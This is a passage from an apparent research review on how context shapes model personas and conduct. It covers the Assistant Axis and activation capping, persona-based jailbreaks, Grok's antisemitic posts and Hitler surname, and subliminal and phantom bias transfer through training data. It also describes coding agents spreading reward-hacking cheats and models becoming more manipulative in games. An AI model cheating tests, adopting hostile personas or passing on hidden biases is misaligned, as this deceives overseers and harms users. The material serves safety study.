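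In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the method to whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and asked each model the same 240 questions under each prompt. They discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, averaged the activations over the remaining answers, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

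The main direction was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were towards one end, and reviewers and consultants were towards the other. The models' ordinary answers, given with no role assigned, were close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of these ordinary answers minus the average over the roles, which gives roughly the same direction as the main one. They found much the same directions in Gemma before post-training, so post-training seems to have selected a region that already existed.

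Steering a model away from the Assistant end changed the identity it claimed. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. With some steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With more, it said it was called C-17 and prayed to the god of the code.

### How well the axis predicts behaviour

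Lu and colleagues also simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The content of a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The latest message therefore seems to matter more than the model's earlier position, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

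The axis is a weaker guide to what the model will do. To test this, they put a model into a role with an unrelated question and then sent one of 440 harmful requests. Across 2,750 such openings, the correlation between the first reply's position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained only about 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm, but far from that end, position is of little use for predicting harm without knowing which character the model has taken on.

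They then used the axis to hold models in place, with a rule they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis (scaled to length one), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the rule adds 2 units of v to reach 5. If the position is 8, nothing changes. Capping at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests. Lu and colleagues chose these settings by comparing many on the same kinds of test, so the figure may somewhat overstate the effect.

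Those jailbreaks show that a persona description can have a large effect in a favourable position. They tell a model to be someone likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence, and then ask a harmful question. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of them succeeded, while the same kinds of question without a persona got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The comparison included no control text of similar length, so other features of the prompts may explain some of the increase.

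A retrieved page is less well placed to change a model's persona. The roles in these experiments came from system prompts or from the user, not from a tool's output. Coding conversations also kept all three models within the Assistant's usual range. One of the messages that kept a model there asked about coverage thresholds in continuous integration, the automated building and testing of code. An agent fixing a build is therefore probably hard to push into a role such as a bard or a ghost.

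But an agent can become a release engineer without leaving the Assistant persona. In Gemma, "engineer" is among the roles nearest the Assistant end. An agent could still present itself as a helpful AI while giving more weight to a blocked build and less to a possible bug, and its position on the axis would barely change. A vector for carelessness might detect this shift better.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) broke a Gemma model's activations into separate features and compared the Assistant's features with those of four role-play personas and of characters in stories. The role-play personas kept many of the features associated with the Assistant's traits and identity, but the story characters did not. An agent might therefore blend a description addressed to "you" into its own persona, but treat the hero of a story as somebody else. This is a guess, because the model in the study was writing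 as these characters, not reading about them.

### Grok's posts and Grok's surname

One instructive public case involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X and can search X and the web. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI's published instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", and embraced the name "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took it offline.

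xAI's explanation came three days later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that a code update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. One of them told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and xAI concluded that this made it reinforce hate speech already in the thread. So Grok's behaviour on 8 July was itself partly a response to text in its context.

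Meanwhile, the name MechaHitler was spreading. By the morning of 9 July, Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) was reporting that Grok had called itself that, and Rolling Stone put the name in a headline. The same day, xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, a release it had planned before the incident.

Users soon noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about it and answered "Israel". In another run, reported by a different user, it searched for its own earlier stances, found news coverage of them and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Grok's system prompt didn't mention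 Musk's views. Willison's best guess was that Grok had the information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so treated his opinions as a guide to its own.

On 13 July, Riley Goodside posted a recording in which Grok 4 Heavy gave its surname as "Hitler" in five separate chats, TechIssuesToday reported. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* also reports that Grok 4 consistently gave this answer when told to return only its surname.

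On 15 July, xAI said that Grok 4 has no surname and so searched the internet, where it found a viral meme about it having called itself MechaHitler. xAI explained the Musk searches similarly, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company.

xAI added two instructions, which Willison reproduces. The first says that responses must come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The other concerns questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. It warns that third-party sources can't be trusted, advises against searching, and tells Grok to "represent the identity you already know, not an externally-defined one". xAI later added "even when asked" to it.

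### From one model's posts to the next model's name

If xAI's account is right, Grok 3's posts on 8 July became Grok 4's self-description within five days. Users and news outlets copied the posts, and search engines indexed the copies. Grok 4 retrieved them because it shared the Grok name and couldn't answer a question about its surname from its weights. It is unlikely to have learned the answer in training, because xAI released it the day after the posts. The surname answers then made news, so a later search for Grok's surname would find more pages linking it to Hitler. Another model could have picked up the name that way, though none of these reports describes it happening.

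It's unclear whether the model or a page it found shortened the meme's "MechaHitler" to the surname "Hitler" in the model's answers. The explanation also comes from xAI, whose accounts outsiders can't fully check. Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed for the 8 July posts is missing from its published prompt history.

The case also doesn't show that Grok 4 adopted the character from the posts. A model that searches for its surname, finds one and returns it has acquired a false belief, like an agent that believes a wrong timeout value. Goodside asked for a surname and no other text, so his chats couldn't reveal anything else about the model's behaviour. A name isn't a persona under the definition in *Where is the Mind?*, because a name alone doesn't come with a stable profile.

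A controlled version of the case could tell the two apart. One group of agents would retrieve a page about the MechaHitler posts, and another would retrieve a page of equal length about a meme that gives the model a harmless surname. Both groups would then do an unrelated job, such as summarising complaints from customers with varied surnames. If the first group treated customers with Jewish surnames worse than the second group did, the page would have affected more than what the agents call themselves. Researchers could also apply the correction test by telling the agents that the name came from a faulty update and checking whether any other change in behaviour persists.

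A name may still affect a model's character. Marks and colleagues cite a result in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to answer other questions as though it lived in the 19th century. A small detail can be evidence about who is speaking, and few surnames carry stronger associations than this one. The comparison is limited, though, because training on the bird names changed the model's weights, while Grok 4 only read about the meme.

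Grok's searches for opinions are closer to adopting an identity, because it presented what it found as its own view. Its two one-word answers differed according to whose views it had looked up, but the model's answers also vary randomly, so two runs are weak evidence that the searches caused the difference.

The new instructions address the cases that caused the embarrassment. Grok should stop searching when someone asks who it is, and it should disregard any results about itself. The instructions would help less if Grok came across a description of itself while researching a question unrelated to its identity. They also direct the model to rely on the identity it already has, but Grok 4 searched for a surname because it didn't have one. xAI may have seen the limits of prompting too. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a note in an earlier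 prompt, from 13 July, saying that a fix to the underlying model was in the works.

### Traits from stories, acquired in training

The clearest evidence on which characters influence a model comes from training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on thousands of short synthetic stories about people, then tested the models in ordinary conversations. The stories had changed the models' weights but weren't in the context during those conversations, so the results don't show what happens when an agent reads a story.

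In one experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helpful person who gives subtly harmful advice after an insult. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these stories gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on stories without sabotage, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. In another experiment, stories hinted only through body language that a character disliked spreadsheets. After these stories, Kimi chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories whose characters seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

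To find out which characters the Assistant took after, the researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different habits. When told not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the habits in case one was easier to learn. After training, the model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. Less obvious resemblances mattered too. The model showed the habits of characters with mugs or diplomas from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations, and the habits of characters with ones from less prestigious universities in 21.7%.

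The researchers think these results may conflict with the persona selection account, because a story about a human who mentions bees isn't obviously evidence about what the Assistant is like, and hardly any character in the pre-training text would have that habit. They suggest that the model learned what tends to come after a certain internal state, and that a conversation with a user produces a similar state if the Assistant resembles the character.

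The context determined which learned habits appeared. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it switched to the dismissive characters' habit. So a persona description could bring out behaviour that it never mentions and that the model learned long before. If a web page can shift the persona, its effect would depend partly on the model's training, and two models could react quite differently to the same page.

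### Text about the model itself

A model might be influenced more by a description of itself than by a description of a fictional character. Grok's system prompt identifies it as "Grok 4 built by xAI", so a page about Grok applies to it directly. An agent that reads about a fictional release engineer first has to take the description as applying to itself. According to the persona selection account, statements about the Assistant are evidence about how the Assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

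A model also has a reason to look for such text, because its training data contains little about itself. Much of what people write about a model appears after its training ends, while pages about its predecessors, which often have nearly the same name, are already online. A model that searches for itself soon after release will therefore find mostly descriptions of older models. People asked Grok 4 for its surname only a few days after its release.

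The evidence against extra influence is weaker but more direct. In preliminary experiments for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AIs passed on traits no more than stories about humans did. The characters' manner mattered more than whether they were machines. However, the AI characters were generic, and a story that uses the model's own name might have a different effect. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training data made the resulting assistant behave worse. Both results come from training, so neither settles what happens when a model reads a page about itself.

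An experiment could have a model read one of three versions of the release engineer page, describing either the model itself by name, another company's model, or a fictional person. With everything else the same, a higher rate of skipped tests after the first version than after the other two would show that using the model's own name makes it more likely to act as the page describes. Researchers should repeat the comparison with the text in the system prompt, because some agents can copy what they read into an identity file that loads there at every start.

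## Attitudes: opinions and social conduct picked up from others' text

The forum thread from the build example, in which developers call the test suite noise, gives no procedure and doesn't describe the agent. It could still lower the weight that the agent gives to a failing test. Somebody in the thread might argue that the old tests check behaviour nobody needs any more, and the agent might accept the argument. The contemptuous tone might carry over into the agent's own writing without any argument. The agent might also take the thread as evidence that developers generally ignore such tests, and so treat ignoring them as normal. (Bias can also pass through words that seem unrelated to it, which is a different mechanism.)

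Language models readily pick up the tone of text in their prompts when they are asked to imitate its writers. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models simulating social media users wrote few toxic replies until their prompts included the users' real comments. Toxic replies then appeared even from models that don't normally write them. Those agents were supposed to resemble the users, though, and an agent fixing a software build has less reason to sound like the people in a thread it reads.

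Earlier judgements can also influence a model without any reasons attached. *AMEL* (2026) had models judge items after 5 to 50 earlier judgements, 90% of them "yes" in one condition and 90% "no" in another. The resulting bias did not grow with the number of earlier judgements.

### Three players and a malicious opponent

Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, tested whether models become more antisocial by interacting with each other. Three copies of a model played a social dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by exploiting the others but everyone does well if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The models also played Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome,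 and Stag Hunt, where cooperation pays best but only if both players cooperate. Each game had five rounds, and in each round the players exchanged one short message and then chose how to treat each opponent.

The system prompts set the personas. The default prompt called the model "a competitive game player" and told it to follow the rules. The benevolent version added that it valued honesty and the well-being of others. The malicious version told it to win by any means and to lie if necessary.

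Before and after each game, the default player answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. Its score for each trait was the share of its answers that fitted the trait. Four of the traits were antisocial: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, willingness to manipulate people, and the view that the ends justify the means. The table shows the average change across those four scores, in percentage points. The last two columns cover games with mixed opponents in which the researchers also added text before every response.

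| Model | Two default opponents | One benevolent and one malicious opponent | Mixed opponents, system prompt repeated | Mixed opponents, system prompt and traits restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | +42.0 | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | +33.5 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | +8.5 | −15.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

The main finding, that default players become more antisocial and more so beside a malicious opponent, holds for two of the four models. Llama's agreeableness also fell by 17 points among default players and by 32 with mixed opponents. Qwen became less antisocial in both settings. For gpt-oss-120b, the antisocial scores hardly changed, and four of the six prosocial scores rose.

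Llama's and DeepSeek's answers shifted even when no player had a malicious prompt, so competing was enough to change them. One version of the prisoner's dilemma also threatened the lowest scorer with being shut down. If the games between default players serve as a rough control, the mixed opponents added about 25 points for Llama and 9 for DeepSeek. The malicious player's messages may not account for all of that increase, because that player presumably made different moves as well, and a player who keeps getting betrayed may answer questions about trust more cynically. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the malicious player's moves and replacing its messages with bland ones.

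### Why repeating the system prompt made things worse

A model pays less attention to its system prompt as a conversation grows. Repeating the prompt to counter this raised the antisocial scores further in Llama and DeepSeek, and Qwen's scores worsened instead of improving. Chang and colleagues explain that traits such as agreeableness come from a model's training and the system prompt doesn't mention them, so repeating it can't protect them.

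This explains why repetition would fail to help, but not why it would do harm. The wording is a likely reason, because the default prompt describes the player's character only as competitive, and repetition put that description in front of the model at every turn. A test with the word "competitive" removed would settle this. Fading attention is also a doubtful explanation for the original drift, because the conversations averaged only 1,200 to 1,850 tokens by the last turn, about the length of a single web page.

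The remedy that worked was to restate the traits the model started with. For each trait on which a player had scored above 85% before the game, the researchers took matching statements from the questionnaire, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect," and added them after the repeated system prompt. By their count, this did better than repeating the system prompt alone in 33 of 40 cases. Llama's antisocial scores rose by 10 points when every turn included the statements, and by about 21 when each turn had only a 50% chance of including them.

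The test itself partly explains this success, though, because the statements came from the same collection of questions used to measure the result. A model that has just been told it believes in kindness will probably answer the next question about kindness accordingly. In three models, the default player won slightly more games with the traits restated than with the system prompt alone, but in gpt-oss-120b its win rate fell from 41% to 20%. Chang and colleagues reported trait scores and win rates, but not how often the default player defected, so the results don't show whether it behaved worse towards the others.

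### After a debate or a long book

Reading alone can shift a model's opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. Some models debated another model with the opposite view on a moral dilemma or on whether to answer a risky request. Others read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors, or researched those works on the web, and then answered 51 political questions.

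The study measured actions separately from stated beliefs. For the political questions, the model did a small task using tools, and another model judged which side its choices supported. In one task, it worked at a border checkpoint and had to admit or refuse a French business traveller without documents. In the published example for the moral dilemmas, the model is asked what it would decide as a city official, which is closer to a second question about its beliefs than to an action. The table shows the percentage of cases that changed.

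| Model | Belief: debate | Belief: reading | Belief: web research | Action: debate | Action: reading | Action: web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 40.6 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 40.0 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 13.0 | 9.5 | – | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | 27.2 | 10.8 | – | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 17.8 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
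| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Debate changed stated beliefs more than reading did in every model that did both. Deliberate persuasion changed GPT-5's even more, with the shift reaching 72.7% when the other model relied on facts. Over ten rounds of persuasion, GPT-5's and Claude's stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing. Reading for longer also had a larger effect, at least for conservative works.

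The actions are harder to interpret. After web research, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 1.7% of cases and its action in 9.9%, nearly the same as after reading whole books. Either research affects actions without affecting opinions, or a model's choices in these small tasks vary by about that much anyway. The second seems likely, because the design includes no neutral text of the same length to show ordinary variation. The choices are also ambiguous. A model that refuses entry to a traveller without documents may be following checkpoint rules, but the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls.

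Other experiments found much more stable opinions. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played characters with assigned values through a series of conversations, and only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters drifted by the strict measure. That measure compared a character's first two conversations with its whole history, including those two, so it would understate a late change. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), models hedged during political role-play but rarely changed their positions. An assigned role may keep a model's opinions stable, whereas Geng and colleagues let the models argue as themselves.

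### From stated attitudes to actions

A model's answers to a personality questionnaire are a poor guide to its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then behavioural tasks from psychology, such as a card game about risk. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in humans, close to the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the human direction. Prompting a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on sycophancy, measured by whether it dropped its answer to a moral question after a user disagreed.

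*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) likewise reports that the stated values of six models matched their actions poorly. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the gap remained when models reasoned explicitly about their values before writing a dialogue. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than correcting the reasoning.

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Nguyen and Hall, 2026) tested whether bad working conditions radicalise agents. The agents summarised documents for a simulated employer. For half of them, a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong. Those agents then expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, a shift of 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shift was 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Some agents also wrote notes for future instances. New agents who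 were given easy work and notes from overworked predecessors showed some of the same shift, though the notes rarely mentioned politics. The study measured survey answers and left sabotage and shirking for later work.

In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing an agent's opinion affects its actions on unrelated tasks. They persuaded an agent built on GPT-4.1-nano to abandon its position on a controversial topic, then gave it a coding problem or a web research task, such as finding ways to quit smoking. A control group had a neutral exchange of the same structure, and a third group had no exchange.

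| Average time on the task | No exchange | Neutral exchange | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Coding | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

Jeong and colleagues emphasise that persuasion lengthened web research by 56% compared with the neutral exchange. But in both tasks the persuaded agents behaved more like agents that had no exchange, so the neutral exchange seems to have been the unusual condition. Agents that resisted the persuasion changed their work about as much as agents that accepted it, and how easily an agent changed its opinion did not reliably predict how much its work changed. The persuasive text affected the work, but probably not by changing the agents' opinions.

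A second experiment gives some support to the opposite view. When the prompt stated a belief just before the research task, agents made 3.2 searches on average, versus 4.4 when it stated disbelief in the same claim. An opinion may therefore affect unrelated work if placed close enough to the task, though the experiment used a small model and gave it an opinion in a rather artificial way.

### What the other agents are doing

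The strongest evidence that agents change what they do comes from groups, where they see others' choices. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute to a common pot. A Qwen agent never cooperated in an all-Qwen group, but it cooperated fully when grouped with four cooperative models under an elected manager. Without a manager, four Claude agents and one Qwen agent still reached 99.5% cooperation over 20 rounds, but cooperation did not hold with two defectors. The agents saw only anonymous labels, so Qwen was responding to what the others did. It may have learned that cooperating was to its advantage in such a group, without becoming more cooperative in general.

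Bad conduct also spreads this way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), coding agents that seldom cheated alone began to cheat after one accepted cheat appeared in their team's shared record. The record also showed that the automatic check let the cheat through, so the agents may have learned what would pass rather than picked up an attitude. A single agent with an empty record also cheated when given one sentence explaining how acceptance worked. Yet most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, and information about the check can't easily explain that.

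*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed a cheating fourth agent in 140 teams, and 332 of the 420 other agents read its message. Agents described cheating as a local custom, with phrases such as "the team norm", and rarely claimed that everybody cheats. There was no clear sign that they then passed the habit to each other. DeepSeek agents that read a post from another ordinary team member cheated in 30 of 46 cases, compared with 15 of 25 for those that didn't. However, ordinary members posted in only 9 of the teams, so the experiment was unlikely to detect such spread. The GPT agents avoided the influence by accident, because they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed and never read the message.

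This suggests that strangers' complaints in the forum thread will influence the agent less than evidence about the project it is working on. The thread can show that some developers ignore failing tests, but the agent is unlikely to treat this as its team's norm unless it thinks those developers are on its team.

### Updating on evidence or drifting

A model should change its opinion when it reads a good argument. Geng and colleagues chose moral dilemmas without an obviously correct answer, and a model that never changed its answers to them would be too rigid. Likewise, an agent that reads a convincing case that certain tests are obsolete should give them less weight. A changed opinion is therefore a problem only if something other than the quality of the evidence changed it.

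Some of the results look like drift by this standard. In the social dilemmas, a default player that gets betrayed has good reason to trust that opponent less. The betrayal is no evidence that manipulation is acceptable in general, yet Llama and DeepSeek agreed more often afterwards with statements that it is. They may have been answering as the player in the game, since the questions came in the same context. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), only 31.5% of 300 conversations kept the same verdict over five turns, and models typically moved towards whichever side the user took. Both sides of these debates are well represented in training data, so the user's position should have given the models little new information.

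Geng and colleagues tested what in the books caused the shift by removing the sentences most relevant to each political question and having the models read the rest. After Grok 4 read conservative works this way, 83% to 90% of its answers on the selected questions shifted, whether 10 or 200 sentences had been removed. The researchers conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information. But Grok also shifted in 77% of cases when it read only the ten most relevant sentences, so either the framing or the specific information seems to be enough. A book's general case for small government is also a reason to change one's mind about many policies it never mentions.

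*Martingale Score* (2025) offers a more formal test. Someone who updates correctly can't predict which way the next piece of evidence will move them, because if they could, they should have moved already. Across many questions, the size and direction of a change should therefore be unrelated to the starting belief. The score is the slope m in

change in belief = c + m × starting belief

Suppose a model ends at 76% confidence on average when it starts at 70%, and at 24% when it starts at 30%. The change in confidence differs by 0.12 across a 0.40 gap in starting confidence, so the slope is 0.3. A positive slope means that the model tends to become more convinced of what it already believed, and a negative slope means that it predictably becomes less convinced. The test requires texts chosen without regard to the model's starting view, so it doesn't fit the debates, where the opponent always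 took the other side.

Researchers could also run simpler comparisons. They could give a model the same two opposing articles in both orders, since a model that weighs arguments should reach about the same position either way. They could replace the strong arguments in a page with weak ones, keep its tone and conclusion, and check whether the model's position shifts as much. In Geng and colleagues' persuasion experiments, appeals to respected people shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs in 64.4% of cases, compared with 72.7% for facts, which suggests that the quality of the reasons made only a modest difference. For an agent, researchers should compare actions too. If the forum thread makes an agent skip tests just as often after every argument in it has been replaced with an insult, the agent is responding to the thread's contempt rather than its arguments.

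## Whether it matters that the same model wrote the text

Language models write some of the pages that agents retrieve, and the work log in the build example might even come from another instance of the model that is reading it. A model may respond more strongly to text written by the same model than to the same text from a person or another company's model. Testing for this effect means changing the author while keeping the reader the same. Alternatively, the author may be irrelevant, and the danger may be that instances of the same model react alike. A page that gets one instance to skip tests will probably get the others to skip them too, even if a person wrote the page.

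### A preference carried by number lists

The best-known reason to suspect an own-text effect is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, with a later version in *Nature* in 2026. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt such as "You love owls" and have it continue short lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then take a student with the same base model as the teacher and fine-tune it on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names owls.

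The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats. One student, whose weights could all change freely, named cats 3% of the time, while another, whose weights could change only in a very restricted way, named them 87% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the shared starting point. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, then under certain conditions a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

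Most of this research concerns favourite animals, which are weak evidence about conduct. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, tested for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false statements. Their teacher and student were both versions of GPT-2, a small, old model. After training on about 250 of the teacher's number lists, the student gave sycophantic answers about 94% of the time, a rise of more than 50 percentage points. The researchers scored the answers with a program that measures the similarity of sentences, which is a crude way to detect sycophancy.

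### When teacher and student differ

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the most careful comparison of matched and mismatched pairs. They used small open models, mostly from the Pythia family, and trained control students on number lists from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives those students' median gain in the probability of naming the animal.

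| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different family | 14% | 2.5 points |

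Some transfer occurred in every row, so the effect doesn't require a shared model, but sharing one made it far larger. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matched pairs in another kind of training, where the student writes text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each next token. In 13 of 30 mismatched pairs, the student acquired more of the preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. But a web page contains only words, not the teacher's probabilities, so the number lists are the better comparison.

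Hidden preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions, and researchers remove every answer that refers to it. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), the remaining data can still pass on biases across model families, and none of the defences that the discoverers of phantom transfer tried could reliably detect them. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which people and models can often spot by reading it. If those traces carry the bias, any model could pick it up from the text, and it would matter much less whether the writer and reader share weights.

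*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) controlled the meaning more tightly by having the teacher paraphrase text faithfully. Two of five preferences passed strongly to the student, but GPT-4.1 nano was both teacher and student, so the experiment can't show whether another model would have picked them up.

### From training to reading

All of these experiments change the student's weights, which reading a web page doesn't do. Cloud and colleagues also tried putting the number lists in the model's context instead of training on them, and the preference didn't transfer, even though the same model had written the lists. This is the most relevant result for an agent that retrieves pages, and it counts against the idea that hidden patterns in a model's own text influence it when it reads that text.

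Even after training, the effect can depend heavily on the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues also argued that the effect was a by-product of LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method. Tang and colleagues weakened that claim by producing the effect with ordinary fine-tuning.

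Irrelevant text in the context can influence a model if researchers select it for that purpose. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) combined many details that had nothing to do with a question and changed how models answered it. Prompts selected on one model often pushed other models in the same direction, more reliably when the models were from the same family. The details worked because of how the model reading them responds, regardless of who wrote them.

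### Six agents and a favourite number

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether a hidden bias can spread between agents that only read each other's messages. They connected six agents in a chain. In one layout each agent wrote to the next down the chain, and in the other the replies then travelled back to the first agent. Only the first agent's system prompt told it to love a particular three-digit number. A user then told it to spread that love.

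The researchers chose the numbers beforehand by trying all 1,000 possibilities on the model and keeping those that most raised its tendency to name a certain animal. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, they chose 613 for lions. After the conversation, each agent answered questions about its favourite animal with its messages still in the context. The researchers discarded the runs (under 1%) in which an agent had mentioned the animal.

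Talking about any number changed the answers, so they also ran conversations about ten random numbers. Compared with those, the selected numbers made the first agent name lions about 20 times as often on average. The ratio was about 6 for the second agent and about 2 for the sixth. Of the ten animals, six showed a statistically reliable difference at the fourth agent, five at the fifth and three at the sixth. The second layout gave similar results.

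The effect on truthfulness was small. In a chain of three Qwen agents, the researchers compared numbers that had raised the model's accuracy on 684 questions about common misconceptions with numbers that had lowered it. The table shows average accuracy after the agents' conversation.

| Agent | After "deceitful" numbers | After "truthful" numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| Second | 73.2% | 73.8% |
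| Third | 73.8% | 74.2% |

The best and worst single numbers differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points. The same model scored 78.7% with no conversation. So for the third agent, a conversation about a favourite number lowered the score by at least 4.5 points, while the choice of number changed it by only 0.4. The first version of the paper had "Viral Misalignment" in its title, but the version on the ICML conference programme has a more modest one, *Thought Virus: Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems*.

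Each network consisted of copies of one model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, so readers and writers were always the same model. Without a mixed network for comparison, the experiment can't show that this mattered. Weckbecker and colleagues expect that in a mixed network several models might come to favour the number but only some would associate it with the animal, which would be a difference between readers. The agents also discussed the number openly, so a person who wrote enthusiastically about 613 might have affected Qwen in the same way.

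### Recognising and preferring AI text

A model might give its own text extra weight if it could recognise it. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from those of people and other models more often than chance, and that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues found that models choosing between items such as products or research papers tended to pick the one described by a language model. This preference could affect agents that shop for users or rank search results. These studies measured which text a model rated higher or which item it chose, but did not test whether a model that prefers a text goes on to behave as the text describes.

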